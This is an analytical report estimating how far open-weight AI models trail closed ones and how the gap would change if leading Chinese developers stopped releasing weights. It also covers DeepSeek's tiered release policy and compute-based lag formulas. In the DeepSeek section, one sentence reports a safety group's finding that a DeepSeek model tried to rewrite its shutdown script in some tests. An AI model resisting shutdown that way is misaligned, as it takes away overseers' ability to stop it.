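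### Which starting lag to use

For two open models, enough tests exist to compare results directly. All the lags below run to the open model's release, so differences in dating do not explain the spread:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | more than 7 months | just under 7 months |
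| CAISI, cyber | – | about 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | about 8 months | about 6 months |

Every government estimate of the lag is longer than the Intelligence Index figure for the same model. The ratio varies from about 1.2 to almost 4, so a public lag cannot be converted into a private one with a fixed multiplier. V4 Pro had the shorter lag of the two models on the Intelligence Index but the longer one in every government test that covered both.

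Most of this evidence fits a starting lag of three to ten months. The low end is the 93 days that Raschka measured for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December, on a public index and only a month after a new record for open models. The high end comes from the threshold analysis of private benchmarks, which includes long waits between open releases and predates GLM-5.2 and both Kimi K3 models. The lag also varies by field. On a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, open models were about seven months behind in September, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page.

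Government estimates of the lag for models released since June 2026 fall between four and seven months, so about six months is a reasonable single figure for general ability. Three months is suitable for comparisons that use only public indices, and ten months for a cautious estimate on unfamiliar tasks.

The choice affects how serious a given loss looks. If removing the leading releasers added three months to the lag, a three-month lag would double, but a ten-month lag would grow by less than a third. The number of months added may also depend on the type of test. If the leading releasers tune their models to public benchmarks more than the remaining developers do, an estimate based on a public index will overstate the loss, because part of the leaders' advantage would disappear on private tests. If the remaining developers tune theirs more, the estimate will understate the loss.

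## Recalculating the lag without the leading releasers

The removal estimate applies the lag formula to the models left after deleting those of the stopped developers. If O_R(t) is the remaining developers' best open score on date t, the estimate is

L_R(t) = t − T(O_R(t))

The loss is the difference between this and the ordinary lag L(t):

L_R(t) − L(t) = T(O(t)) − T(O_R(t))

This is the time the closed frontier took to rise from the remaining developers' best score to the best open score overall.

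Published scores allow the calculation on two dates in 2026. Removing every Chinese model, as in scenario B, lengthens the lag from about 6 months to 17 on 28 May, but only from 3 months to 6 on 3 December. New American models explain part of the difference between the two results, and the rest comes from the timing of releases and the use of two different indices.

### Scenario B in May 2026

The scores that Epoch AI published with its May study are enough to rebuild the closed frontier. These closed models each set a new record on the ECI:

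| Closed model | Released | ECI | Days before 28 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.7 | 623 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.8 | 527 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 145.1 | 429 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.3 | 407 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 148.1 | 352 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 294 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.2 | 233 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 191 |

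The best open-weight model on 28 May was Kimi K2.6, with 151.6 points. Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model to pass that level, so the lag was 191 days. Without Chinese models, the best would have been OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with 140.8 points. OpenAI's o1 was the first closed model to pass that level, which gives a removal estimate of 527 days, or about 17 months, and a loss of 336 days. (The table gives the date of the o1 version that Epoch AI scored; counting from o1's first appearance on 5 December would add 12 days.) The capability gap grows from 7.8 points to 18.6.

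A later refit of the index did not change which closed model Kimi K2.6 or gpt-oss-120b matched. Each was only about 0.2 points lower in Epoch AI's scores from the summer.

The score of gpt-oss-120b is uncertain, though, with a range of 135.3 to 148.0 points. If the closed models' scores are held fixed, the low end would put it 623 days (roughly 20 months) behind, and the high end 352 days (roughly 12 months).

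The estimate may also be too high because some American open models had no ECI score. Google's Gemma 4 31B, released in April, appears in Epoch AI's table without one. It was the strongest American open model on the Intelligence Index until the end of May, with 39 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Nemotron 3 Ultra launch announced* (2026). An ECI score for Gemma 4 would have shortened the estimate only if it was above o1's 142.8. To bring the estimate below a year, the model would have had to beat o3, which scored 6.5 points above gpt-oss-120b.

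The result also depends on the cutoff date. On 31 May, three days after Epoch AI's data ends, Nvidia announced Nemotron 3 Ultra, which scored 48 on the Intelligence Index. Kimi K2.6 had scored 54 a month earlier. If the index did not change in between, that one model cut the gap between the best American and Chinese open models from 15 points to 6.

### How much of the 17 months was waiting

When OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, it was 231 days behind the closed frontier. The other 296 days of the May estimate are simply the time since then, during which no non-Chinese open model with an ECI score did better. Epoch AI's scores also give removal estimates for earlier dates:

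| Date | Best open model | Lag | Best non-Chinese open model | Lag | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 41 days | Llama 3.1 405B | 41 days | none |
| 31 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 45 days | Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 141 days | 96 days |
| 5 August 2025 | Qwen3-235B | 111 days | gpt-oss-120b | 231 days | 120 days |
| 28 May 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 191 days | gpt-oss-120b | 527 days | 336 days |

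In the summer of 2024, Chinese developers could have stopped releasing models without immediately affecting the open frontier, because Meta had the best open model. Six months later, DeepSeek-R1 was almost nine points ahead of any open model from outside China. OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 limited the setback from a halt in Chinese releases to about four months. By May 2026, that setback had nearly tripled, because Chinese open models had gained another six points and gpt-oss-120b still had the best non-Chinese score.

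The threshold analysis behind the figure of 8 to 10 months for private benchmarks includes the opposite test, which keeps only Chinese open models. The gap was nearly the same back to July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1, and notably longer for earlier dates. So from mid-2024 to the spring of 2026, Chinese developers were usually the first open developers to reach a new level, or close to it. The test doesn't measure how far the other open developers trailed, so removing the Chinese models could add three months to the gap or eleven.

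### Scenario B in December 2026

Using the Progress Index, Raschka puts the lag on 3 December at 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model. Ergo scores 323 points, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached on 9 June. With Ergo in place of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag would grow by 84 days, the time between the releases of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and the capability gap would grow from 31 points to 45.

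Non-Chinese developers had released several strong models since the spring. In mid-October, Lambert judged that Meta's Muse Spark Open and Reflection AI's Beam had cut the gap between the best American and Chinese open models roughly in half. Muse Spark Open accounted for most of that narrowing. Lambert placed it somewhat above Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which had matched a closed model from early March on the Intelligence Index. On that index, Muse Spark Open was therefore at most about seven and a half months behind when it came out. Beam was weaker, so it could not change a removal estimate, which depends only on the best model left.

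Amazon published scores for most of these models alongside Ergo's. The Intelligence Index scores in the table below come from Artificial Analysis' November comparison page, *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, except for Ergo's, which is the figure Lambert and Brand recalled in their podcast. AutomationBench-AA tests models on work in business software, and Terminal-Bench Science tests them on scientific research tasks.

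| Model | Intelligence Index | DeepSWE | AutomationBench-AA | Terminal-Bench Science | Amazon's unpublished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 77.9 | 73.3 | 35.7 | 58.6 |
| Ergo | about 38 | 74.2 | 70.0 | 21.3 | 65.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 32 | 69.5 | 62.2 | 5.7 | 44.3 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 31 | 67.3 | 45.6 | 2.9 | 51.3 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 26 | 59.1 | 57.8 | 3.1 | 39.4 |
| Muse Spark Open | – | 56.6 | 49.7 | 1.0 | 28.1 |
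| Beam | 18 | 42.0 | 48.5 | 1.0 | 26.4 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed, April 2026) | – | 69.2 | 47.3 | 6.3 | 55.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed, May 2026) | – | 60.1 | 45.6 | 9.0 | 40.8 |

Without Ergo, the best non-Chinese open model in this table is behind GPT-5.5 on every benchmark except AutomationBench-AA. GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April, so on the other three benchmarks the lag on 30 November would have been more than seven months under scenario B. Ergo beats both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on all four, which fits Raschka's matching date of 9 June. The December estimate therefore depends heavily on Ergo, and the company that released it may not release another open model.

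The loss also varies by task type. It is zero on Amazon's own tasks, because Ergo is ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro there. Amazon kept the data for those tasks out of Ergo's training, but it drew the tasks from its own businesses, where its model could have an advantage. On Terminal-Bench Science, Kimi K3.1 Pro is well ahead of Ergo, and no other open model in the table scores above 6.

### Comparing May with December

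The estimated lag added by losing Chinese models fell from eleven months in May to three in December, partly because of when the estimates were made. The May estimate came ten months after gpt-oss-120b's release, and the December estimate came two days after Ergo's. On their release days, gpt-oss-120b was 231 days behind and Ergo was 175, a difference of only 56 days.

The indices also give different lags for the same models. In Epoch AI's summer ECI scores, DeepSeek V4 Pro had 149.7 points, just under GPT-5, which was eight and a half months older. On the Intelligence Index, V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind at release. GLM-5.2 was 6.9 months behind on the ECI and 3.4 months behind on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis produces both the Intelligence Index and the Progress Index that Raschka used, so an ECI estimate for December might well be longer than 177 days.

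One way to compare the dates without using days or points is to ask how much of the distance between the best non-Chinese open model and the closed frontier Chinese open models cover:

(O(t) − O_R(t)) / (C(t) − O_R(t))

Here C(t) is the closed frontier's score. On the ECI in May, Chinese models covered 10.8 of 18.6 points, or 58%. The share was higher on the Intelligence Index, where Kimi K2.6 had 54 points and GPT-5.5 had 60 at the end of April, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). Gemma 4, the best American open model, had 39, so Chinese models covered 15 of the 21 points between it and GPT-5.5, or 71%. On the Progress Index in December, they covered 14 of 45 points, or 31%. The share depends partly on which tests an index contains, but a fall from well over half to under a third suggests that non-Chinese developers gained ground.

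### Scenario A

Scenario A still includes Chinese models from developers other than the four leading releasers. The best remaining open model on the ECI in May was MiniMax-M2.5, with 147.4 points. OpenAI's o3-pro was the first closed model to reach that level, 352 days earlier.

| Date and index | Nobody stops | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2026, ECI | 191 days (Kimi K2.6) | 352 days (MiniMax-M2.5) | 527 days (gpt-oss-120b) |
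| 3 December 2026, Progress Index | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | at most 177 days (probably Ergo) | 177 days (Ergo) |

The May figure for scenario A depends on a very small margin. MiniMax-M2.5 scored only 0.2 points more than o3, and if it had scored slightly below o3, the lag would have been 407 days. The figure is also probably too high, because Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, which has no score in Epoch AI's table, tied with Kimi K2.6 for first place among open models on the Intelligence Index in April. By that measure, scenario A would not have increased the lag at the time.

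Amazon continues releasing models in both scenarios, so its model Ergo limits the December lag to at most 177 days in each. The strongest Chinese model from outside the four was Hy4, from the internet company Tencent, which scored 35 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, compared with about 38 for Ergo. If the Progress Index ranks them in the same order, Ergo is the best remaining model in December whether or not the other Chinese developers stop too. Before Ergo, whether they stopped did make a difference, because the best American model on the page was Inkling 2 Small, with 31.

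The four leading releasers also contribute very unequally. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 33 points, GLM-5.3 scored 32 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B scored 20, all below Hy4. In early December, a single Moonshot AI model accounted for the whole first-day loss. If only the other three developers had stopped releasing models, the open frontier would not have moved.

However, the ranking can change quickly. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the leader on 20 October, scored 30 on the November version of the index, two points below GLM-5.3, which was already out in October. A removal estimate for scenario A therefore reflects a close contest for second place at one point in time. Scenario C needs no such estimate because its lag depends only on the ceiling.

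### What the estimates leave out

A removal estimate shows how far behind the remaining developers would be on the first day of a stop. Users would not notice that gap on that day because they would still have Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the stop came on 3 December, the measured lag would start at 93 days and rise until another open model matched Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The removal estimate helps to date that moment. The closed frontier took 84 days to get from Ergo's level to Kimi K3.1 Pro's. If the remaining developers progressed steadily at a relative pace of r, they would need 84/r days, and the lag when they caught up would be

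93 + 84/r days

If the remaining open-weight developers improved at the closed frontier's pace (r = 1), they would catch up on 25 February 2027 with a lag of 177 days, the same as the removal estimate. At half that pace, they would catch up in late May with a lag of 261 days.

Even if American open models advanced at the closed frontier's pace, their lag would usually be longer than 177 days, because that figure was measured when Ergo was new. Between April and December, the best American open model changed about once every two months, from Gemma 4 to Nemotron 3 Ultra, Muse Spark Open, Inkling 2 Small and then Ergo. If new leaders kept arriving at that rate, and each was 175 days behind at release, as Ergo was, the lag would average about a month more than that, or nearly seven months.

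These lags come from a public index. A starting lag of six months fits the government tests better, and adding 84 days to it would give almost nine months. This assumes that the distance between Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro is the same on those tests, which can't be confirmed because there are no government results for Ergo.

Deleting models from the record also means assuming that the other models would have been just as good, and released just as early, without them. If a remaining developer relied on the deleted models, as Nvidia did on DeepSeek's, its own models would have been weaker or later, and the estimated lag is too short.

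The estimate could also overstate the lag. It counts only models released while strong Chinese models were freely available, and some developers may have held back a model because it would have attracted little attention next to Kimi or DeepSeek. If so, they would release such models once the leading developers stopped. However, Lambert observes that Western open models get far more use than Chinese ones of similar size and performance, even though the Chinese models usually come out first. Western developers therefore already had a reason to release models that were not the best, so this effect may be small.

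The best remaining model may be a poor replacement for some users. Muse Spark Open's licence requires companies with revenue above $20 million a month to get a separate agreement. The licence also covers the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether other developers may train on them. For people who need a model that runs on modest hardware, losing Alibaba's releases could matter more than losing Moonshot AI's. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B is too far from the open frontier to affect the estimates, but it scored 20 on the November index, ahead of Beam, which has 501 billion parameters, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which has 120 billion and scored 14.

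## What happened when developers closed, delayed or returned

Past changes in release policy show how other developers respond when one holds back, which a removal estimate leaves out. Meta went about eighteen months without publishing a large open-weight model, Alibaba has kept several of its best models closed, and Z.ai and DeepSeek have delayed releasing weights or set conditions on them. Each time, other developers continued to advance the open frontier, mostly because they were already ahead of the developer that held back or close behind it.

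### Meta's absence

According to *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026), the open models that people compared with the closed frontier before 2025 were almost always Meta's Llamas. Meta lost its lead among open models while it was still publishing weights. Llama 3.1 405B set the record score for open models on 23 July 2024, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B narrowly beat it 58 days later. Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, only matched DeepSeek-V3, released 100 days earlier, and scored 6.7 points lower than DeepSeek-R1. On 8 April 2026, Meta launched its next major model, Muse Spark, as a closed model.

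These models took the open lead in turn, according to the ECI scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026:

| Open-weight model | Developer | Released | ECI | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 23 July 2024 | 129.1 | 33 days |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | 19 September 2024 | 129.4 | 91 days |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 12 December 2024 | 131.2 | 91 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 26 December 2024 | 133.1 | 105 days |
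| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 139.9 | 34 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May) | DeepSeek | 28 May 2025 | 142.2 | 162 days |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 | 100 days |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | 229 days |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | 173 days |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | 153 days |

(Counting from o1's first appearance, DeepSeek-R1's lag is 46 days.)

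Chinese developers had already replaced Meta as the leaders in open-weight AI by the time Llama 4 disappointed. The average lag in the table rises from 71 days for the first five models to 163 days for the last five, but *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that the lag on the Intelligence Index has narrowed since DeepSeek-V3. The 33-day lag for Llama 3.1 405B depends on the edition of the ECI. In Epoch AI's October 2025 scores, GPT-4o was slightly ahead of Llama 3.1 405B, which makes the lag 71 days.

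Meta's closed model, Muse Spark, gives a more direct estimate of how far Meta's absence set open models back. It scored 155.1, 3.5 points more than Kimi K2.6, which was released twelve days later. Closed models first reached Muse Spark's score on 5 February 2026, so if Meta had published its weights, the open frontier would have been 112 days behind on 28 May instead of 191. The 79-day difference is uncertain, because the low end of the range for Muse Spark's score (151.5) is no better than Kimi K2.6's score.

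The setback was much larger for anyone who could not count on Chinese models. If Muse Spark's weights had been available, the lag under scenario B would also have been 112 days in May, instead of 527. Much of the 17-month estimate for scenario B therefore resulted from one American company's decision to keep one model closed.

Meta resumed releasing open weights in October 2026 with Muse Spark Open, but the model ranked behind the best Chinese open models, so it did not advance the open frontier. Lambert thinks it was probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, although Meta had already released version 1.3 as a closed model. A few days earlier, Meta had launched a stronger closed model, Muse Wonder, which Lambert ranked behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks.

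### Alibaba's closed flagships

Alibaba has combined open and closed releases since at least January 2025. The table compares four of its closed models with its best open-weight model at the time, using Epoch AI's scores and version dates:

| Closed model | Version date | ECI | Best open Alibaba model | ECI | Closed model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max | 25 January 2025 | 133.5 | Qwen2.5-72B | 129.4 | 4.1 points |
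| Qwen3-Max | 24 September 2025 | 144.9 | Qwen3-235B | 145.8 | −0.9 points |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 31 March 2026 | 149.1 | Qwen 3.5 397B | 146.1 | 3.0 points |
| Qwen 3.6 Max Preview | 20 April 2026 | 150.2 | Qwen 3.5 397B | 146.1 | 4.1 points |

Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best ECI score rose by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a lead of 3 to 4 points equals about 2.5 to 3.5 months. Alibaba's own open models passed Qwen2.5-Max after about three months, when the first Qwen3-235B came out in April 2025. Qwen3-Max had no lead, but its score is very uncertain, and Epoch AI tested its Instruct version against an open model trained to reason.

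Publishing all four closed models would not have shortened the overall lag on any day up to late May 2026. DeepSeek-R1 was already ahead of Qwen2.5-Max, and Alibaba's own open model was ahead of Qwen3-Max. Qwen 3.6 Plus would have taken the open lead from Kimi K2.5, but GPT-5 was the first closed model to reach either score, so the matching date would have stayed the same. Qwen 3.6 Max Preview came out on the same day as Kimi K2.6, which scored higher. (Alibaba released another closed model, Qwen3.7-Max, on 19 May, but it has no ECI score.)

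Releasing Alibaba's closed flagships would have shortened the lag if other developers had stopped publishing weights. If Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek had published none and Alibaba had published all of its own, the best open model on 28 May would have been Qwen 3.6 Max Preview, 233 days behind the closed frontier. With Alibaba's flagships closed, as in scenario A, the lag would have been 352 days.

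### One developer stopping, or several

Other developers could replace Meta because many of them were competing for the same position. In February 2026, Lambert described the open field as far more crowded than the closed one, which had four substantive providers. Epoch AI's scores show how much the lag depends on having a close second and third:

| Date | Developers removed | Best open model left | Lag |
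|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July 2024 | none | Llama 3.1 405B | 41 days |
| 31 July 2024 | Meta | Mistral Large 2 | 113 days |
| 31 July 2024 | Meta and Mistral | Qwen2-72B | 505 days |
| 28 May 2026 | none | Kimi K2.6 | 191 days |
| 28 May 2026 | Moonshot AI | GLM-5.1 | 294 days |
| 28 May 2026 | Moonshot AI and Z.ai | MiniMax-M2.5 | 352 days |
| 28 May 2026 | all Chinese developers | gpt-oss-120b | 527 days |

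Losing Meta at its peak would have added 72 days to the lag. Losing Mistral as well would have added more than a year, even though Qwen2-72B scored only 1.9 points lower than Mistral Large 2. The closed frontier had barely moved between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, so a small difference in score meant a long lag. Businesses would have faced the longer lag even if only Meta had stopped, because Mistral's licence did not allow commercial use. But the setback would have been short, because Qwen2.5-72B arrived 50 days later and beat all three models.

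The May 2026 figures are uncertain because Epoch AI's table does not show whether GLM-5.1 has open weights. If GLM-5.1 is excluded, removing Moonshot AI alone increases the lag to 352 days.

If the current leaders stopped releasing models, the damage would probably also be greater than in the historical cases, because Meta and Alibaba chose what to withhold and when. Meta closed its flagship after its open models had fallen well behind, and Alibaba mostly withheld models that others had matched. A government order would remove the strongest open models whether or not anyone was ready to replace them. It could also affect several developers at once, and those still publishing might slow down too because, as Lambert points out, Chinese developers build on one another's innovations.

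### Delays

If a developer always publishes weights *d* days after launching a model, the lag at each release is *d* days longer, but the delay does not make the lag grow from one release to the next.

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back the weights for about two weeks. The two dates reported for the model are 17 days apart, so the delay may have added 17 days to its lag. A similar delay by Moonshot AI added 12 days to the lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

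Outsiders cannot tell a delay from a closure until the developer releases the weights. Z.ai's launch of GLM-5.4 to subscribers in November, for example, could have been the start of either.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks. The company restated its commitment to open weights but will now approve their release separately from access through its website and API, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). A model can therefore be available online while its weights stay private.

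The policy covers four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models, then assigns the new model a tier. The model's overall benchmark ranking does not affect the tier (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026).

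| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | below the strongest open-weight model | standard safety assessment |
| L2 | at least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | red-line analysis, risk mitigation, testing without guardrails, committee approval |
| L3 | at least equal to the leading closed models | committee approval, and a red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin |

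A red-line analysis compares the risk that remains after mitigation with the level DeepSeek considers unacceptable. DeepSeek also records how much risk a model adds to what already exists. For L2 models, DeepSeek prefers mitigations that still work after the weights are public and will consider releasing the model in phases, according to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

Testing without guardrails matters because the downloaded weights do not include the filters on DeepSeek's servers. According to ChinaTechNews, the safety organisation Concordia AI reported about a week before the policy appeared that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them.

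The policy leaves DeepSeek a lot of discretion. An ethics committee of at least seven people from the company's own teams grants approval and may invite outside experts, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analyses of safety margins. Outsiders may therefore find it hard to tell how strictly the company applies the rules.

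### The lag if every developer adopted the policy

Scenario C assumes a fixed capability ceiling, but DeepSeek's policy does not set one directly, because both of its reference points move as new models come out. If every developer adopted this policy, the lag would depend mainly on how committees treated L2 models. A model that beats the best open model in a risk area is at least L2 in that area, so L1 releases alone could never advance the open frontier there.

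L3 would probably matter less at first. None of the ten record-setting models in the table above matched the best closed model on its release day, so all ten would have been L2 if the tiers applied to general ability. But a model can be L3 in one area while trailing overall. For example, Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot AI published, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). On AISI's simulated network attack, however, Kimi K3 got further than GLM-5.2 but not nearly as far as the best American models, which would make it L2.

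To see how much the committees' decisions matter, suppose that every developer adopted the policy on 3 December 2026 with a lag of six months, and that without it the lag would have stayed there:

| How committees treat L2 models | Lag in December 2027 | Lag in December 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| approve all of them immediately | 6 months | 6 months |
| approve all of them after a three-month delay | 9 months | 9 months |
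| approve all of them until June 2027, then none | 12 months | 24 months |
| approve none of them | 18 months | 30 months |

The third row is closest to scenario C as originally defined. Committees might behave this way if their red lines stayed fixed while models kept improving, so that in June 2027 the best open models reached the highest risk the committees would accept.

The lag could also grow in only one risk area. Moonshot AI cut hacking data before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, and other developers could also weaken a model in the area that would block its release. Open models might then keep improving in general ability while falling further behind on hacking. Small models would probably be unaffected, since most would be L1. On 4 December, the day after DeepSeek published its policy, TechNode reported that Alibaba had released the weights of one such model, Qwen4-35B-A3B.

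L3 would become more important if closed developers slowed down. Anthropic has postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). In a longer pause, open models could catch up with the closed frontier, and developers would then have to document a safety margin to publish stronger weights.

The rule would also weaken if even one strong developer ignored it. If Amazon, for example, published a model that beat every other open model in all four risk areas, that model would become the new open reference. Other developers could then treat any weaker model as L1 and publish it after a standard assessment.

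## What the remaining developers could do with their compute

Whether Amazon or anyone else could take the lead in open-weight AI depends partly on compute, the processing power used to train and run models. A developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute can usually reach their current level later, once better methods have reduced the compute needed and its own compute has grown. By rough estimates, Meta could stay about two months behind OpenAI if it published its best models, and a start-up spending $2 billion a year on research compute would be eight to eleven months behind.

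### From a compute ratio to a lag

The calculation uses effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the gains from better software, including both algorithms and training data. If a year of software improvements lets a developer reach the same capability with a third of the training compute, a fixed amount of training compute provides three times as much effective compute.

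Suppose the leaders' effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, and a follower with the same software has 1/R as much compute. The leaders were at the follower's current level L years ago, where g^L = R. Solving for L and converting to months gives

months behind = 12 × log(R) / log(g)

The lag grows with the logarithm of the compute advantage, so even large differences in compute produce moderate lags. At 13-fold yearly growth, doubling the leaders' advantage adds about three months to the lag, whether the advantage was twofold or fiftyfold before.

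Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, a figure it labels speculative, and that training Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴, about one-eleventh as many. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommended assuming that training compute grows four to five times a year. Better data and techniques also cut the compute needed to develop an equally capable model to about a third each year, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Multiplying the two gives a growth factor of about 13 a year (4.5 × 3), and the formula then puts Kimi K2.5 about 11 months behind GPT-5.

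By point estimate, it was under six months behind, having come out 173 days after GPT-5.

The prediction is off by even more than this, because the formula compares developers at the same date. If the leaders' training compute kept growing fivefold a year after GPT-5, they were using about 24 times as much as Kimi K2.5 when Moonshot AI released it, and the predicted lag is 15 months. That growth is uncertain, because GPT-5 itself used less training compute than the older GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, and there is little data on closed models' training compute after early 2025.

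### How fast effective compute grows

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimated that training compute was growing by a factor of 5 a year, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. The rate of software progress is much less certain. Epoch AI's newsletter on the subject gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

Other estimates fall across that range. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about three times a year from the falling prices of open models, although that measures the cost of running models, not training them. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* estimated 6.3 times. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measured how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability level falls. This is the most relevant rate for a follower, but also one of the hardest to measure. A commenter on the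 LessWrong version thought 60 was too high for catch-up progress and 3 too low.

With training compute growing fivefold a year, the predicted lag for Kimi K2.5 changes as follows:

| Software gain per year | Growth in effective compute | Lag at an 11-fold ratio | Lag at a 24-fold ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10× | 12.7 months | 16.6 months |
| 3× | 15× | 10.8 months | 14.2 months |
| 6.3× | 32× | 8.5 months | 11.1 months |
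| 10× | 50× | 7.5 months | 9.8 months |
| 50× | 250× | 5.3 months | 6.9 months |
| 60× | 300× | 5.1 months | 6.7 months |

Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the software rate. If training compute grows four or six times a year instead of five, the 7.5-month figure changes by less than half a month. The estimates in the rest of this section use growth factors of 50, based on Epoch AI's best guess, and 15, based on the older software figure of three times a year.

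The formula also assumes that everyone gains equally from the same software, which may overstate how much small developers benefit. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If new methods generally help more at larger scale, a developer with little compute gains less from copying them. But those experiments used about 200 million times less compute than Kimi K2.5's training run, so they are weak evidence about models of that size.

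### How well compute has predicted the lag

Three open models have both an ECI score and a training-compute estimate that can be set against a closed model of about the same date:

| Open model | Closed model | Compute ratio | Predicted lag | Measured lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | o1 | 10 | 7–10 months | 1.5 months |
| gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5 | 13 | 8–12 months | 7.6 months |
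| Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5, scaled up to January 2026 | 24 | 10–14 months | 5.7 months |

The formula comes closest for gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI released it two days before GPT-5 and trained it with about 7% as much compute. Since one company made both models, differences in know-how should matter less than in the other two pairs. The match could still be luck, because the figure for GPT-5's compute is speculative and gpt-oss-120b's score is uncertain enough that the lag could be anywhere from two to eleven months.

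The two Chinese models performed much better than expected for their compute, probably because methods and model outputs spread between developers. DeepSeek-R1's ratio is also a guess, because it depends on the assumption that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o with little extra training.

More compute doesn't always produce a better model. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of the training compute for xAI's Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶ operations, almost eight times the figure for GPT-5, but Grok 4 scored 2.6 points lower. Eight open models released between May 2025 and January 2026 each took between 4.0 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, yet their scores differed by up to 7 points. Two of them, gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, came out 11 days apart and used almost the same compute, but Qwen3-235B scored 5 points higher. American developers might therefore not match the Chinese leaders' models even with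 as much training compute.

Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) calls it surprising that closed models have not pulled further ahead, given how much more compute their developers had for training and research. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) partly explains this by arguing that the overall compute gap has probably not changed much, so the capability gap has not either. This fits a steady lag, but it doesn't explain why the lag is shorter than the formula predicts. The same article expects the compute gap between American and Chinese developers to last at least two or three years, because of export controls and China's limited chip production.

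On this record, the formula's estimate is high for a developer that learns from its rivals as quickly as DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, but it may be about right for one that doesn't.

### What the developers have

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. But owning chips is different from having them available for training. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Google and Amazon rent out much of their capacity, and that Google and Meta also use chips to recommend content and advertisements. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and outside analysts thought that recommendation systems took about half of Meta's compute in mid-2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.)

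Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what the AI laboratories themselves use. Those estimates cover only five American developers, so the others have to be compared by spending or funding:

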